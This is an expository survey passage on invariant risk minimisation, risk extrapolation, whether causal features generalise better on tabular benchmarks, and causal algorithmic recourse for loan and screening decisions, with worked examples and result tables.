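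Solving the two-level problem directly is hard because each step of the outer search requires a full inner search. A shortcut is to penalise the distance between w and the best predictor for each environment, but this penalty grows without limit as Φ comes closer to removing X2. If Φ multiplies X2 by a small number c, the best predictor compensates by multiplying its weight on X2 by 1/c, so its distance from w grows as c approaches zero.

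Arjovsky and colleagues instead let Φ produce the prediction itself, fix w at the number 1, and penalise the gradient of each environment's risk with respect to w. The result, called IRMv1, is

minimise Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ × (dRₑ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ]

The gradient is zero in an environment if scaling all predictions slightly up or down would not reduce the error there. λ sets the weight of invariance relative to accuracy. In the linear example, the gradient for the prediction X1 is zero in every environment. For 0.5·X1 + 0.5·X2, the gradient is zero when s² = 1 but −1.5 when s² = 4, and the nonzero gradient adds a penalty of 2.25λ. With these two environments, the only linear predictions without a penalty are X1 and the constant 0, and the constant has twice the error of X1.

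A further experiment, Colored MNIST, used images of handwritten digits coloured red or green. The task is to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9), but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong. Colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and only 10% at test time, so during training it predicts the label better than shape does. Ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy on the training environments and 17.1% on the test environment. IRM reached 70.8% and 66.9%, and its test accuracy was not far below the 73.0% of a model trained on greyscale images.

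But IRM does not always select the causal parents. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) restates IRM's objective as choosing the predictor with the lowest total loss among those that are invariant across the training environments. In the table of subsets above, two predictors are invariant, and the one that uses both features has half the error of the other. IRM would choose that one and so rely on X2, which invariant causal prediction discards by taking the intersection of the invariant subsets.

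### Risk extrapolation

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, proposed a simpler penalty. Their method, V-REx, adds the variance of the risks across the m training environments to the total risk:

minimise Σₑ Rₑ + β × Var(R₁, …, Rₘ)

Risk extrapolation (REx) is based on the idea that new environments may differ from the training environments in the same ways that the training environments differ from each other, but by more. If a model's error is 1 in one environment and 2 in another, extending that change by the same amount gives an error of 3. If the errors are equal, the extrapolated error is the same. A second version, MM-REx, directly minimises the worst extrapolated error. It calculates extrapolated errors as weighted sums of the training errors, where the weights add up to 1 but some may be negative (here −1 × 1 +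 2 × 2 = 3).

Equal risks can be enough to identify causes. Krueger and colleagues proved this for linear models in which the features include all the causes of Y, the environments come from interventions on the features, and the noise in Y is constant. If interventions set each feature to three different values, only the causal predictor has the same risk in every environment. Any other predictor's risk is a quadratic function of the value a feature is set to, so at most two values can give the same risk.

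The standard linear example shows why the condition on the noise matters. Take two environments with s² = 1 and s² = 4. The causal predictor has errors of 1 and 4, because Y is harder to predict in the second environment. Using X2 itself as the prediction gives an error of 1 in both. V-REx scores the effect X2 better than the cause X1 for every value of β, because X2 has both a lower total risk and a lower variance of risk across environments. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a poor fit from noise that no model could predict, and that it performed poorly in simulations where the noise in Y varied.

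The methods give four different results on these two environments:

| Method | What must match across environments | Prediction it selects | Error with s² = 1 if X2 becomes −Y plus noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression on pooled data | Nothing | 0.29·X1 + 0.71·X2 | 5.5 |
| Invariant causal prediction | Weights and error distribution | None (rejects every subset) | – |
| IRM | Best final predictor | X1 | 1 |
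| V-REx with very large β | Size of the error | X2 | 9 |

IRM succeeds here because it requires only the average of Y given the features to stay the same across environments, so the noise can vary. V-REx has the advantage when only the distribution of the inputs changes and Y depends on them in the same way everywhere. In that case, every representation that keeps all the inputs is already invariant, so IRM's constraint adds nothing, but V-REx still gives more weight to the environments with the largest errors. V-REx clearly outperformed IRM on versions of Colored MNIST in which the mix of digits or colour shades also changed between environments.

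On the original task, V-REx reached 68.7% at test time, about the same as IRM. These results depended heavily on how the researchers chose λ, β and other settings. Krueger and colleagues also report results on a version of the task with settings chosen using only data from the training environments, as someone facing an unknown environment would have to. Ordinary training, IRM and V-REx all scored about 52% on this version.

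### How many environments are enough

Arjovsky and colleagues proved that in a linear setting, invariance across enough varied training environments implies invariance across all environments. Their theorem requires about d − r + d/r training environments, where d is the number of observed inputs and r is the number of independent features that Φ keeps. With 1,000 inputs and ten features, that means about 1,090 environments. They could not prove a similar result for non-linear models, although two environments were enough in their image experiment.

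Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found exactly how many training environments IRM needs in a simple model of classification. In their model, some hidden features have the same relation to the label in every environment, while others, called "environmental" features, have a relation to the label that varies. The learner sees only a mixture of these features and has unlimited data from each environment. If the mixture and the learned representation are linear, IRM is guaranteed to find the right predictor only when there are more training environments than environmental features. Otherwise, some predictor that uses environmental features satisfies IRM's constraint and has a lower risk than the right one, so IRM selects it instead.

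For example, suppose there are two environmental features, A and B. In the first environment, the average of A is +1 or −1 depending on the label, while B is pure noise. In the second, they swap roles. Neither feature is invariant, but their sum has the same relation to the label in both environments, so IRM would use it. In a third environment, where the averages of both features have the opposite sign, the sum would be badly misleading. Training on that environment as well would rule the sum out. But with more environmental features there are more such combinations, and each new environment removes only one degree of freedom. Rosenfeld and colleagues also give conditions under which a predictor that uses only environmental features satisfies the constraint and still has a lower error than the right one.

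The standard linear example has one misleading feature, so two environments are enough to meet the threshold. Photographs may have thousands of incidental features, and a researcher is unlikely to have enough environments for that many.

For non-linear models the result is worse, because no similar number of training environments guarantees success. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the invariant features close to the training data, but everywhere else uses all the features, as ordinary training would. Almost all the training examples fall in the region where it uses only the invariant features, so the IRMv1 penalty is close to zero. With 100 environmental features, one version of this predictor differs from the right one on at most about four training examples in a million. But if a new environment is far enough from all the training environments, nearly all of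 its examples fall outside that region, and the predictor does no better there than ordinary training. If the environmental features also reverse their relation to the label strongly enough, it gets almost every case wrong.

The theorem shows that a bad solution can score almost perfectly on IRM's objective, so a low penalty is no evidence that a model will work in a very different environment. It doesn't show that training will find such a solution, because that depends on the network and the optimiser, and the theorem assumes nothing about either. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that if the training environments covered the whole range of possible ones, IRM would be safe but unnecessary, since ordinary training should do as well. They extend all these results to V-REx and several other alternatives.

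### Repairs since 2020

Some proposed repairs change the penalty. In *Risk Variance Penalization*, Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020) replace the variance in V-REx with the standard deviation. They prove that the new penalty finds a robust predictor and derive a way to tune its strength. But the failure results of Rosenfeld and colleagues also apply to this version, because the training environments don't provide enough information and changing the penalty can't add any.

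Much recent work therefore focuses on the environments. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a misleading feature can look invariant when the environments do not vary the right factors. If every training hospital used the same brand of scanner for its sickest patients, the brand would be an invariant predictor of severe illness. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which applies IRM to text classification, avoids this problem by deliberately varying the strength of the misleading correlations across its training sets. That is a fair test of IRM, but it requires knowing in advance which correlations are misleading.

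Cheng and colleagues (2026) also construct their own environments in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, to transfer reasoning skills from one model to another. They build groups of problems that share the same logical structure, because ordinary collections of reasoning problems are not grouped this way. Here the designer needs to know only what should stay the same, which is easier to specify for logic problems than for patients.

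Other methods try to find the environments in a single mixed dataset. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) describes an earlier method, ZIN, which uses additional information about each example to learn how to divide the data while also learning the invariant features. *ProME* (2026) infers a division into two groups from a model's internal representation. It then repairs the candidate models' final classifiers before comparing the models, whereas standard two-stage methods compare them first.

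No method of this kind can work from the data alone. A program given only X and Y will divide the data the same way under both of the earlier coin models, so it can't use the division to determine which variable is the cause. It needs a further assumption or more information, such as the additional variables that ZIN uses.

Peters and colleagues showed that their guarantee still holds when the data are divided by a variable that Y doesn't influence, such as one recorded before Y. Dividing by Y or one of its effects can destroy the invariance. If a researcher split the hospital's patients into those who went home early and those who stayed, recovery would be common in the first group and rare in the second, even among patients with the same severity and treatment. Random splits preserve the guarantee but don't help identify causes, because the resulting groups all have the same distribution.

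In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026), who co-wrote the original IRM paper, describes the evidence that IRM improves on ordinary training as limited. One reason given is that the optimisation problem is hard, so researchers have to rely on approximations such as IRMv1. Another is that a label carries too few bits of information to determine which mechanism a model has learned. For example, a classifier may label an image "waterbird" based on the bird or only on the water behind it.

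Lopez-Paz therefore proposes looking for invariance in the longer answers of language models. The model generates several perspectives on a question, such as those of a rheumatologist, a haematologist and an endocrinologist on the same symptoms. It answers from each perspective, then extracts what the answers have in common, or declines to answer if they have nothing in common. Written reasoning can also reveal that a model relies on the background of a picture, provided that the reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer.

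The proposal is a sketch without experiments, and it treats prompts as environments. Two prompts to the same model differ only in how the question is asked, whereas two hospitals differ in how their data arose. Comparing prompts may filter out an answer that depends on the wording, but all three specialists would still repeat a confounded comparison found in every medical textbook. Lopez-Paz accepts that prompts can't expose errors shared by the whole training corpus, and suggests adding other models, retrieved documents or real-world experiments.

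## Do causal features predict better in new places?

The argument for using only causal parents in a new environment concerns the worst case. As long as the equation for Y stays the same, a linear predictor built on all the parents keeps the same error however much the features change, while some change in the features can make any other linear predictor's error arbitrarily large. But hospitals and states may differ only mildly, so the predictor with the smallest worst-case error may not be the most accurate one where it is used.

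Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, test the idea on 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each task has training domains and a new domain. For example, a model trained on data from the United States outside New England predicts whether employed adults in New England earn at least $56,000. Some domains are groups of people rather than places. The diabetes task splits people by race, and the unemployment task holds out people without a high school diploma.

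### Sorting the features and training the models

Nastl and Hardt sorted the features of every task using published research, government sources and a medical practitioner's advice. They called a feature causal only if it almost certainly affects the target and it is hard to argue that the target affects it. The arguably causal features include these, plus any whose effect on the target is plausible but uncertain, or that may both affect the target and be affected by it. Anti-causal features are those the target almost certainly affects. In the diabetes task, education, sex, marital status and past smoking count as causal. Obesity, diet and exercise are only arguably causal, because a diagnosis also changes how people live. High blood pressure and heart disease are anti-causal.

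The strict sets were small. The diabetes task has 25 features, of which 4 are causal and 17 are at least arguably causal. For predicting death in hospital, only 5 of 7,491 features were in the strict set.

For each feature set, Nastl and Hardt trained 12 to 23 kinds of model, including boosted decision trees, neural networks and methods designed for changing domains, and tried 50 settings of each. They chose the settings and the best version of each model by accuracy on held-out data from the training domains, and used data from the new domain only for the final test. The main results come from about 42,000 trained models.

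### The results

Allowing for error bars, models that used all the features had the highest accuracy in all 16 tasks, both in the training domains and in the new one. With the same allowance, models that used the arguably causal features did at least as well in every task as models that used the strictly causal ones. In seven tasks, models that used only causal features did little more than predict the most common label for everyone.

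In seven tasks, models using all features lost significantly less accuracy when moved to the new domain than models using only causal features. The causal models had the smaller loss only in predicting hospital deaths, where they predicted the majority label.

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, used the same feature groups on several of these tasks, and their averages show the size of the differences. XGBoost, a widely used program that combines many decision trees, had these accuracies:

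| Features | Training domains | New domain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 81.2% | 69.9% | 11.3 points |
| Arguably causal | 84.8% | 76.7% | 8.1 points |
| All | 85.2% | 77.0% | 8.2 points |

Most of the gain comes from adding the arguably causal features. Adding the remaining features hardly changes the result, so these averages are better evidence against using only a strict list of causes than against causal selection in general.

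Five tasks had anti-causal features. Used alone, these features predicted no better than a constant guess in the training domains, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain. But adding them to the causal or arguably causal features improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks.

The special-purpose causal methods did not help either. Nastl and Hardt could run IRM, risk extrapolation and three related methods on the eight tasks with at least two training domains. None of the five beat standard models trained on the arguably causal features in any of these tasks. Their accuracy was mostly between that of standard models trained on the causal features and that of standard models trained on the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction returned causes in only 1 of 6 tasks. The PC algorithm, which infers causal arrows from conditional independences, returned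 causes in 4 of 14, and one of its supposed causes of unemployment was the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year.

The experts may have sorted some features wrongly, so Nastl and Hardt removed causal features one at a time, added single features to the arguably causal sets, and tried 500 random subsets of features per task. Subsets beat the full set only in a task about whether students answer a question correctly. All the random subsets that beat it left out the skill the question tested, which is about as clear a cause of a right answer as any feature in the study.

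### Why the causal features lost

One reason is that extra features do little harm in large tables, while missing ones can do a lot. Wan, Gorantla and colleagues (2026) calculate both effects for linear regression in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary*. With n examples and noise of variance σ², each redundant feature adds roughly σ²/n to the expected squared error. With 10,000 examples, 50 redundant features raise the error by about half a percent of the noise variance. Leaving out an informative feature, as an expert can do by striking out every doubtful cause, adds an error that does not shrink with more examples.

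Even without a change of domain, the ideal feature set is the target's Markov boundary, which includes its direct effects and the other parents of those effects as well as its causal parents. Given these features, all others are redundant. Wan and colleagues simulated 3,450 tasks in which the training and test data had the same distribution. Using the true boundary instead of all features cut median error by 35% for ridge regression but only 4% for XGBoost, which already ignores most useless features. When they estimated the boundary with causal discovery, using it rarely beat using all features.

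Nastl and Hardt suggest a further explanation. If the domains differ only in how common each kind of person is, the best prediction for each kind is the same everywhere. A model that is close to optimal in one domain is then close to optimal in all of them, and there is no reason to discard any features.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, instead examined how much each feature's relation to the target differs between domains, using Nastl and Hardt's plots for three tasks with especially large gaps between the causal and all-features models. Several of the features that shifted most were labelled causal, including race and place of birth in the income task, and age and difficulties with vision and cognition in a task on public health insurance. Many non-causal features barely shifted. Machlanski and colleagues conclude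 that either the causal labels are wrong or there are hidden confounders, and that the all-features model relied on the stable features.

That conclusion is somewhat premature if the plots compare the target's distribution given one feature at a time, because invariance applies to all the parents together. In the two hospitals described earlier, 58% of treated patients recover in the first and 70% in the second, even though treatment is a true cause, severity is recorded, and no confounding remains once both are known. A large shift in the target's distribution given a single causal feature may mean only that another cause has changed.

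Some of the splits also break the invariance assumption. The hypertension task separates people by body mass index, and Nastl and Hardt cite obesity as a risk factor for hypertension. The task on public health insurance separates people with a disability from people without one, so difficulties with vision and cognition are nearly equivalent to the domain. When a cause of the target defines the domain and is not among the model's features, the theory gives no reason to expect the remaining causes to predict equally well in both domains.

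Reddy and colleagues attribute this mainly to hidden confounders whose distribution differs between domains. A state's economic policy may affect both household income and who receives food stamps. A non-causal feature can then improve predictions by serving as a proxy for the missing variable. If a hospital doesn't record frailty, a note that a patient uses a walking frame may improve the forecast, even though taking the frame away would not help the patient recover. In one of their simulations, Y rises with X within every environment, but regression on the pooled data shows Y falling as X rises. IRM and V-REx gave much the same wrong result. Adding summary statistics of X for each environment recovered the right direction, and adding a feature related to the hidden confounder improved the predictions further.

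Machlanski and colleagues add a synthetic test of their own. They generate data from

y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise

where x is the causal feature, r is a list of non-causal features, and s is 1 during training. If s is still 1 at test time, regression on all the features predicts better. If s becomes −1, regression on x alone does. Suppose a is 1, r is a single feature with weight 1, and every variable has variance 1. The all-features model then has a squared error of 1 when s is 1 and of 5 when s is −1, while the error of the model with x alone is 2 in both cases.

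The test shows that the 16 tasks don't prove causal features can never help. Nastl and Hardt don't claim that they do. They write that their findings don't contradict the theory, and that its assumptions probably fail in tables like these. The test doesn't undermine their practical advice to use every feature either, since Machlanski and colleagues give a reason why that advice worked. The test is also slightly odd because r appears in the equation for y. If that equation is read as structural, r is a cause of y whose effect reverses, and the theory assumes that a cause's effect can't reverse.

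### Causal knowledge with a few labelled examples

Nastl and Hardt's models had no labelled data from the new domain, but a hospital that adopts a model can often label a few dozen of its own cases. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, ask when causal knowledge helps then. They study linear regression with plenty of data from the old domain and a small labelled sample from the new one, called the target sample.

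Their example is the diagnosis of skin cancer in a population with a different skin tone. One symptom looks different in the new population, and a second symptom may or may not. Someone who knows the causal graph can narrow the choice to two models trained on the old data. The safer model uses only the causes of the disease. The other also uses the second symptom, and predicts better if that symptom looks the same in both populations. Choosing between them requires a sample from the new population.

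Kostin and colleagues prove that it can do so reliably when the gap in error between the best candidate and the others is large relative to

log(number of candidates) / (number of labelled target examples)

For an outcome with a noise variance of 1, ignoring the theorem's constant factors, the threshold with 16 candidates and 100 labelled examples is 2.77/100, or about 0.028. A gap of 0.1 in squared error is well above that, but a gap of 0.01 would take about 280 examples to detect. The number of candidates matters much less than the number of examples because the threshold grows only with its logarithm. With 100 examples, going from 16 to 1,024 candidates raises the threshold only to 0.069.

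The threshold is also necessary. Even with two candidates and unlimited data from the old domain, no algorithm can reliably exploit a gap much smaller than this. To see why, suppose one candidate is the best possible predictor. The gap then equals the average squared difference between the two candidates' predictions, so a gap of 0.01 means that the predictions typically differ by 0.1. Detecting a difference of 0.1 against noise of size 1 takes on the order of 1/0.1² = 100 examples. (Choosing wrongly between the two costs only the gap itself.)

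Simply picking the candidate with the lowest error on the target sample is not good enough. The general guarantee for that method needs a gap of around the square root of the threshold, 0.17 instead of 0.028 in the example. Kostin and colleagues use a more careful procedure:

1. Split the target sample in half, and train a new model on the first half alone.
2. Discard every candidate whose predictions are too far from those of the new model. If none is left, use the new model.
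3. On the second half, combine the remaining candidates into a weighted average, discard those too far from the average, and repeat until nothing changes or no candidate is left.

The second step protects against candidates that are worse than starting from scratch. When the conditions are favourable, the number of target examples needed to get within ε of the lowest possible error falls from the order of d/ε to the order of d, where d is the number of features. For 50 features and ε = 0.01, this is a drop from 5,000 examples to 50, again ignoring constants. Kostin and colleagues report that experiments on real-world causal benchmarks support the theory.

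The theorem holds for any list of candidates, even if they weren't chosen for causal reasons. Causal knowledge helps by keeping the list short and making it likely to include a good candidate. A list of every subset of 50 features would have a threshold of about 0.35 with 100 examples. Training from scratch on those examples gives an excess error on the order of 50/100 = 0.5, so very little of the advantage would remain. Kostin and colleagues also show that in linear causal models, large changes to the mechanisms produce large gaps between candidates. Causal knowledge is therefore most useful when the new domain is very different, which is consistent with its poor results on tabular data where most relationships hardly changed.

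### Does accuracy in a new domain measure causal learning?

The standard linear example, with s² = 1, shows how large a shift has to be before a benchmark rewards a causal model. In training, the model with both features has half the squared error of the causal model, 0.5 against 1. Now let X2, the effect of Y, be c·Y plus noise in the new domain, where c was 1 in training. The two-feature model's error becomes

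0.25·(1 − c)² + (1 − 0.5·c)² + 0.25

This stays below 1 until c falls to about 0.38. The non-causal model would still rank first on a benchmark in which the link between Y and its effect weakens by half.

On such a benchmark, whatever raises accuracy in the training domains also raises it in the new one. Nastl and Hardt's three feature sets fit this pattern, since they rank in the same order in both. A model that learned the true causes perfectly could still rank last, so ranking last is weak evidence that a method failed to learn them. To reward causal learning, a benchmark needs a misleading correlation that weakens greatly or reverses in the new domain. Machlanski and colleagues call this spurious correlation reversal, a condition that Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo discussed in 2024. Colored MNIST has such a reversal by design.

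High accuracy in a new domain does not show that a model has learned causes either. Barometer readings help predict the weather in every country, but they don't cause it. Nastl and Hardt recall a more dangerous case, in which a model was trained on data from 78 hospitals to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. Patients with a history of asthma had a lower death rate, but only because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A model that learned this pattern could be accurate in every new hospital with the same policy and still be wrong about what happens to asthmatics treated at home.

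Reddy and colleagues propose a different kind of score, which they call sign consistency. It starts from mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Let φ be the features that a model has computed from its inputs, and E the environment. The information that the model's prediction carries about Y is then

I(φ; Y | E) + I(Y; E) − I(Y; E | φ) − residual

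The first term, conditional informativeness, is how much the features reveal about Y within an environment. I(Y; E) is how much the mix of outcomes differs between environments. I(Y; E | φ), the concept shift, is how much the environment still reveals about Y once the features are known. The residual is information in the features that the final prediction fails to use. (Reddy and colleagues average this formula with a second one of the same kind.)

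Sign consistency is the fraction of checks in which a term improves when the model gets a larger feature set. Conditional informativeness improves when it rises, and concept shift improves when it falls. Each task has three pairs of feature sets to compare: causal with arguably causal, arguably causal with all, and causal with all. Each pair gets one check on data from the training domains and one on data from the new domain. Six tasks therefore give 36 checks, and a score of 0.89 means that 32 succeeded.

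Reddy and colleagues, in *When Shifts Happen*, the version of the study for the ICLR conference in 2026, report these scores alongside accuracy in the new domain with all features:

| Method | Consistency of conditional informativeness | Consistency of concept shift | Accuracy in the new domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.89 | 0.89 | 77.0% |
| IRM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 64.9% |
| Simple neural network | 0.75 | 0.89 | 73.3% |
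| Group DRO (minimises the worst group's error) | 0.69 | 0.94 | 72.3% |
| V-REx | 0.64 | 0.89 | 63.1% |

They use the first column to explain XGBoost's success. But IRM ranks second in that column and is 8 points less accurate than the neural network below it, and the methods have nearly the same concept-shift scores. Reddy and colleagues' formula for the metric does not include accuracy, although they describe the metric as counting how often a term improves when accuracy does.

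Sign consistency does not measure causal learning either. Within an environment, adding a feature never reduces the information that the whole set contains about Y. If a model kept all of this information, its conditional informativeness would never fall, whether the new features were causes of Y, effects of Y or stand-ins for a hidden confounder. A high score therefore mostly means that the model uses the information in the features it is given.

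The estimates behind the scores look unreliable as well. The concept shift cannot exceed the uncertainty in the label, which is at most 1 bit for a yes-or-no label, but Reddy and colleagues report a concept shift of about 2 in the raw features for seven of their eight datasets. Sign consistency depends only on whether a term rises or falls, so a constant error would cancel out, but an error that grows with the number of features would not.

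## Algorithmic recourse: advising people how to change a decision

Algorithmic recourse is advice to a person on what to change to reverse an unfavourable automated decision, such as the refusal of a loan. Giving this advice requires knowing the effects of an intervention, so a model that only predicts well isn't enough. The bank owns the model, so it can easily check the model's output for any set of features. It is harder to know how an action would change the applicant's features and real ability to repay.

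### From the nearest accepted profile to an action

Wachter and colleagues proposed an early form of such advice in 2017, the counterfactual explanation. It is the profile most similar to the applicant's that the model would accept. Let x₀ be the applicant's features and h the model's decision. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, write the search as

minimise dist(x, x₀) over profiles x,
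such that h(x) ≠ h(x₀) and x is plausible.

Here dist measures how much two profiles differ, and a profile is plausible if, for example, many real applicants have similar ones. Despite the name, the search involves no counterfactual in the causal sense, because it does not determine what would happen to this applicant after an action. Karimi and colleagues prefer to call the result a contrastive explanation.

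In their example, a bank approves a loan if salary + 5 × balance is at least $225,000. The applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank, which gives a score of $200,000. If only the salary changes on paper, it has to reach $100,000. But people in this example save 30% of their salary, so that balance = 0.3 × salary + a personal term, and a raise therefore lifts the balance as well. Working out the effect of a raise to $85,000 takes three steps:

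1. Infer the personal term from the applicant's current figures. It is 25,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = 2,500.
2. Intervene by setting the salary to 85,000, leaving the balance equation and the personal term as they are.
3. Predict the new balance, 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = 28,000, and the new score, 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000.

The applicant is $25,000 short, and each extra dollar of salary adds 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5 dollars to the score, so a raise of $10,000 is enough.

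Recourse is a search over actions instead of profiles:

minimise cost(A; x₀) over feasible actions A,
such that h(x_A) ≠ h(x₀) and x_A is plausible,

where x_A is the profile that the three steps predict after action A. The applicant could also get the loan by raising the balance directly to $30,000. That profile is closer to the current one than a salary of $85,000 with a balance of $28,000. But if cost is the change as a share of each feature's range, raising the balance costs about twice as much as getting the raise.

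Karimi and colleagues prove that the best action never takes more effort than a feasible and successful action taken directly from a counterfactual explanation. For 50 people in a German credit dataset whom a model had classed as risky, the actions taken from explanations required 39% more effort on average when the model was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree. For one 32-year-old man, the nearest accepted profile differed only in being six years older, but he could instead apply a year later for $800 less credit. These comparisons assume that the causal equations, which the researchers fitted by linear regression, are correct.

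Feasibility also depends on the causal graph. People can't set their own credit score directly, but other actions may change it, whereas race can't change at all. Some actions add to a feature without cutting it off from its usual causes. An applicant who borrows money from family can keep saving 30% of salary, so the balance equation should stay, with the borrowed sum added.

Ignoring side effects can also make the recommended change too small. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) gives an example, restated here in dollars. A lender requires monthly income to exceed spending by $1,000, and an applicant's income exceeds spending by only $500. A $500 raise would be enough if the applicant's spending stayed the same. If they spend 80 cents of every extra dollar, they need a $2,500 raise, and if they spend all of it, no raise will help.

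### When the causal equations are uncertain

The loan calculation relies on the exact equation for the balance as well as the arrow from salary to balance. Suppose that the personal term is symmetric around zero and that its sign flips for anyone who earns more than $80,000, so that thrifty people become spenders once they are well paid. The distribution of balances at each salary would stay the same, so nobody could detect the flip from records or a randomised trial. But after the raise, the applicant's balance would be 25,500 − 2,500 = $23,000, and the score would still be $200,000.

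Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, use a pair of models like this to prove that nobody can in general guarantee recourse without knowing the true equations, whatever the amount or kind of data. The exception is when an action has no effect on other features. They therefore aim for a high probability of success, and propose two methods that require only the causal graph and the absence of hidden confounders.

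One method assumes that each feature is an unknown function of its causal parents plus normally distributed noise. It uses a Gaussian process to average over many functions that fit the data, which gives a range of possible outcomes for the applicant. The advised change must put the average predicted score above the approval threshold by a safety margin, a chosen multiple of the score's standard deviation.

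The other method doesn't assume a form for the equations. It estimates the average result of an action among people who match the applicant on every feature the action doesn't affect. This is an interventional estimate for a group rather than a counterfactual one for the applicant. The recommended action takes more effort because it has to work for the group.

Karimi and colleagues tested the methods on simulated loan applicants with seven features, where they could compute the true result of every action. With logistic regression as the bank's model, the results were:

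| Causal equations used for the advice | Advice that succeeded | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| The true equations | 100% | 15.8 |
| One set of linear equations fitted to data | 19% | 15.4 |
| One set of flexible equations fitted to data | 41% | 15.6 |
| Average over many equations (Gaussian process) | 100% | 18.0 |
| Group average (neural network) | 94% | 23.7 |

A method that relies on one fitted set of equations recommends the smallest action that crosses the threshold, so a slight error in the equations can make that action fail. Here, recommending actions about 14% larger than the ideal minimum made the advice reliable. The risk also depends on the bank's model. When a random forest made the decisions, even advice from the linear equations worked 94% of the time.

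### Acceptance and improvement

An applicant who borrows $5,000 from family reaches a balance of $30,000 and gets the loan, but is no more able to repay it. The advice has changed the model's prediction but not the outcome the bank wants to predict. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) calls a change in the decision "acceptance" and a change in the real outcome "improvement".

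Their example is a hospital that uses a model to screen visitors who have no recent Covid test. Symptoms are a good sign of infection, so the model relies on them. The cheapest way for a visitor to get in may be to take cough drops, which suppress the symptom and leave the infection as it was. Causal recourse as described so far can recommend this, because it models how features affect each other but leaves the true outcome Y out of the graph. It requires only that

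P(the model accepts | do(A), x₀) ≥ the chosen probability of success.

Improvement-focused recourse replaces this condition with

P(Y is favourable after the action | do(A), x₀) ≥ the chosen probability of success.

Only actions on direct or indirect causes of Y can change Y, so the search can skip the symptoms and consider vaccination. If the full equations are known, the calculation can use everything known about the visitor, including current symptoms, which are evidence about whether the visitor is infected. If only the graph is known, the calculation uses the average effect among people who share the visitor's features that vaccination doesn't change, such as postcode.

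The hospital could instead make its model rely less on symptoms, but that would make the model less accurate. König and colleagues therefore change the advice, dropping the requirement that it lead to acceptance. They argue that a hospital that promised to admit anyone who took cough drops would be making "a binding commitment to misclassification". Without a promise, visitors could take the cough drops and still be turned away by a later model.

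An accurate model will usually accept people who have really improved. It may still reject some of them, because individual advice uses the person's old features, and a model that uses only the new ones may fail to detect the improvement. König and colleagues therefore design a second predictor that also uses the old features. In their experiments on synthetic and semi-synthetic data, improvement-focused advice led to both improvement and acceptance, given correct causal knowledge.

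Improvement isn't always what the person needs. Someone who wants to contest a decision needs to know how the model reached it, including any reliance on symptoms. König and colleagues also accept that gaming a predictor may be justified if its task is morally questionable. An applicant with a single deadline may reasonably prefer an easy action that works today.

The easiest action becomes riskier when many people take it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that selects software engineers for interview partly by how active they are on the code-sharing site GitHub. Suppose that 1,000 applicants are active, of whom 700 are qualified, and 1,000 are inactive, of whom 100 are qualified. The company invites any group in which at least half are qualified. If it advises the inactive applicants to become active, and they all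 install a tool that posts code automatically, then all 2,000 will be active but only 800, or 40%, will be qualified. A model refitted to the new data would reject everyone, including the 700 qualified people whom the old model accepted.

Advice to get a master's degree in software engineering would be more likely to stay valid after the model is refitted, because the degree teaches skills that the job requires. König and colleagues prove that advice stays valid if, once the new features are known, the action a person took gives no further information about whether they are qualified. This condition can fail when a person acts on an effect of the target, or when the content of the advice depends on such an effect, even if the person acts on a cause. In their experiments, counterfactual explanations and ordinary causal recourse often invalidated themselves in this way, while improvement-focused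 advice stayed valid across a wide range of simulated settings.

### Designing the model and the advice together

If advice changes the data and the data change the next model, a bank could plan for the whole cycle. Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, published in July, look for a model that stays the same when the bank refits it to people who have followed its advice. The model predicts a score as a weighted sum of the features, with weights w. The advice is the action that raises the predicted score the most after subtracting a quadratic cost:

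a = (κ/2) C⁻¹ G w

The matrix C represents the effort needed to change features, G describes how changing each feature affects the others, and κ is larger when people can act with less effort. The applicant's own features don't appear in the formula, so everyone gets the same advice, including people who already score well.

A case with one feature shows why causes and symptoms behave differently. Let x have mean 0 and variance 1, let the best prediction of the outcome y be x itself, and set C = G = 1 and κ = 2. The first model has a weight of 1, so everyone raises x by 1. If x causes y, with an effect of 1, y also rises by 1 and the refitted weight is still 1. If x is only a symptom, y does not change and the weight drops to 0.5, because the model has no constant term to absorb the shift. The next round of advice is weaker, so the weight partly recovers, and it eventually settles at about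 0.68. With κ above 4, the weight never settles, and at κ = 6 it ends up alternating between 0.87 and 0.13.

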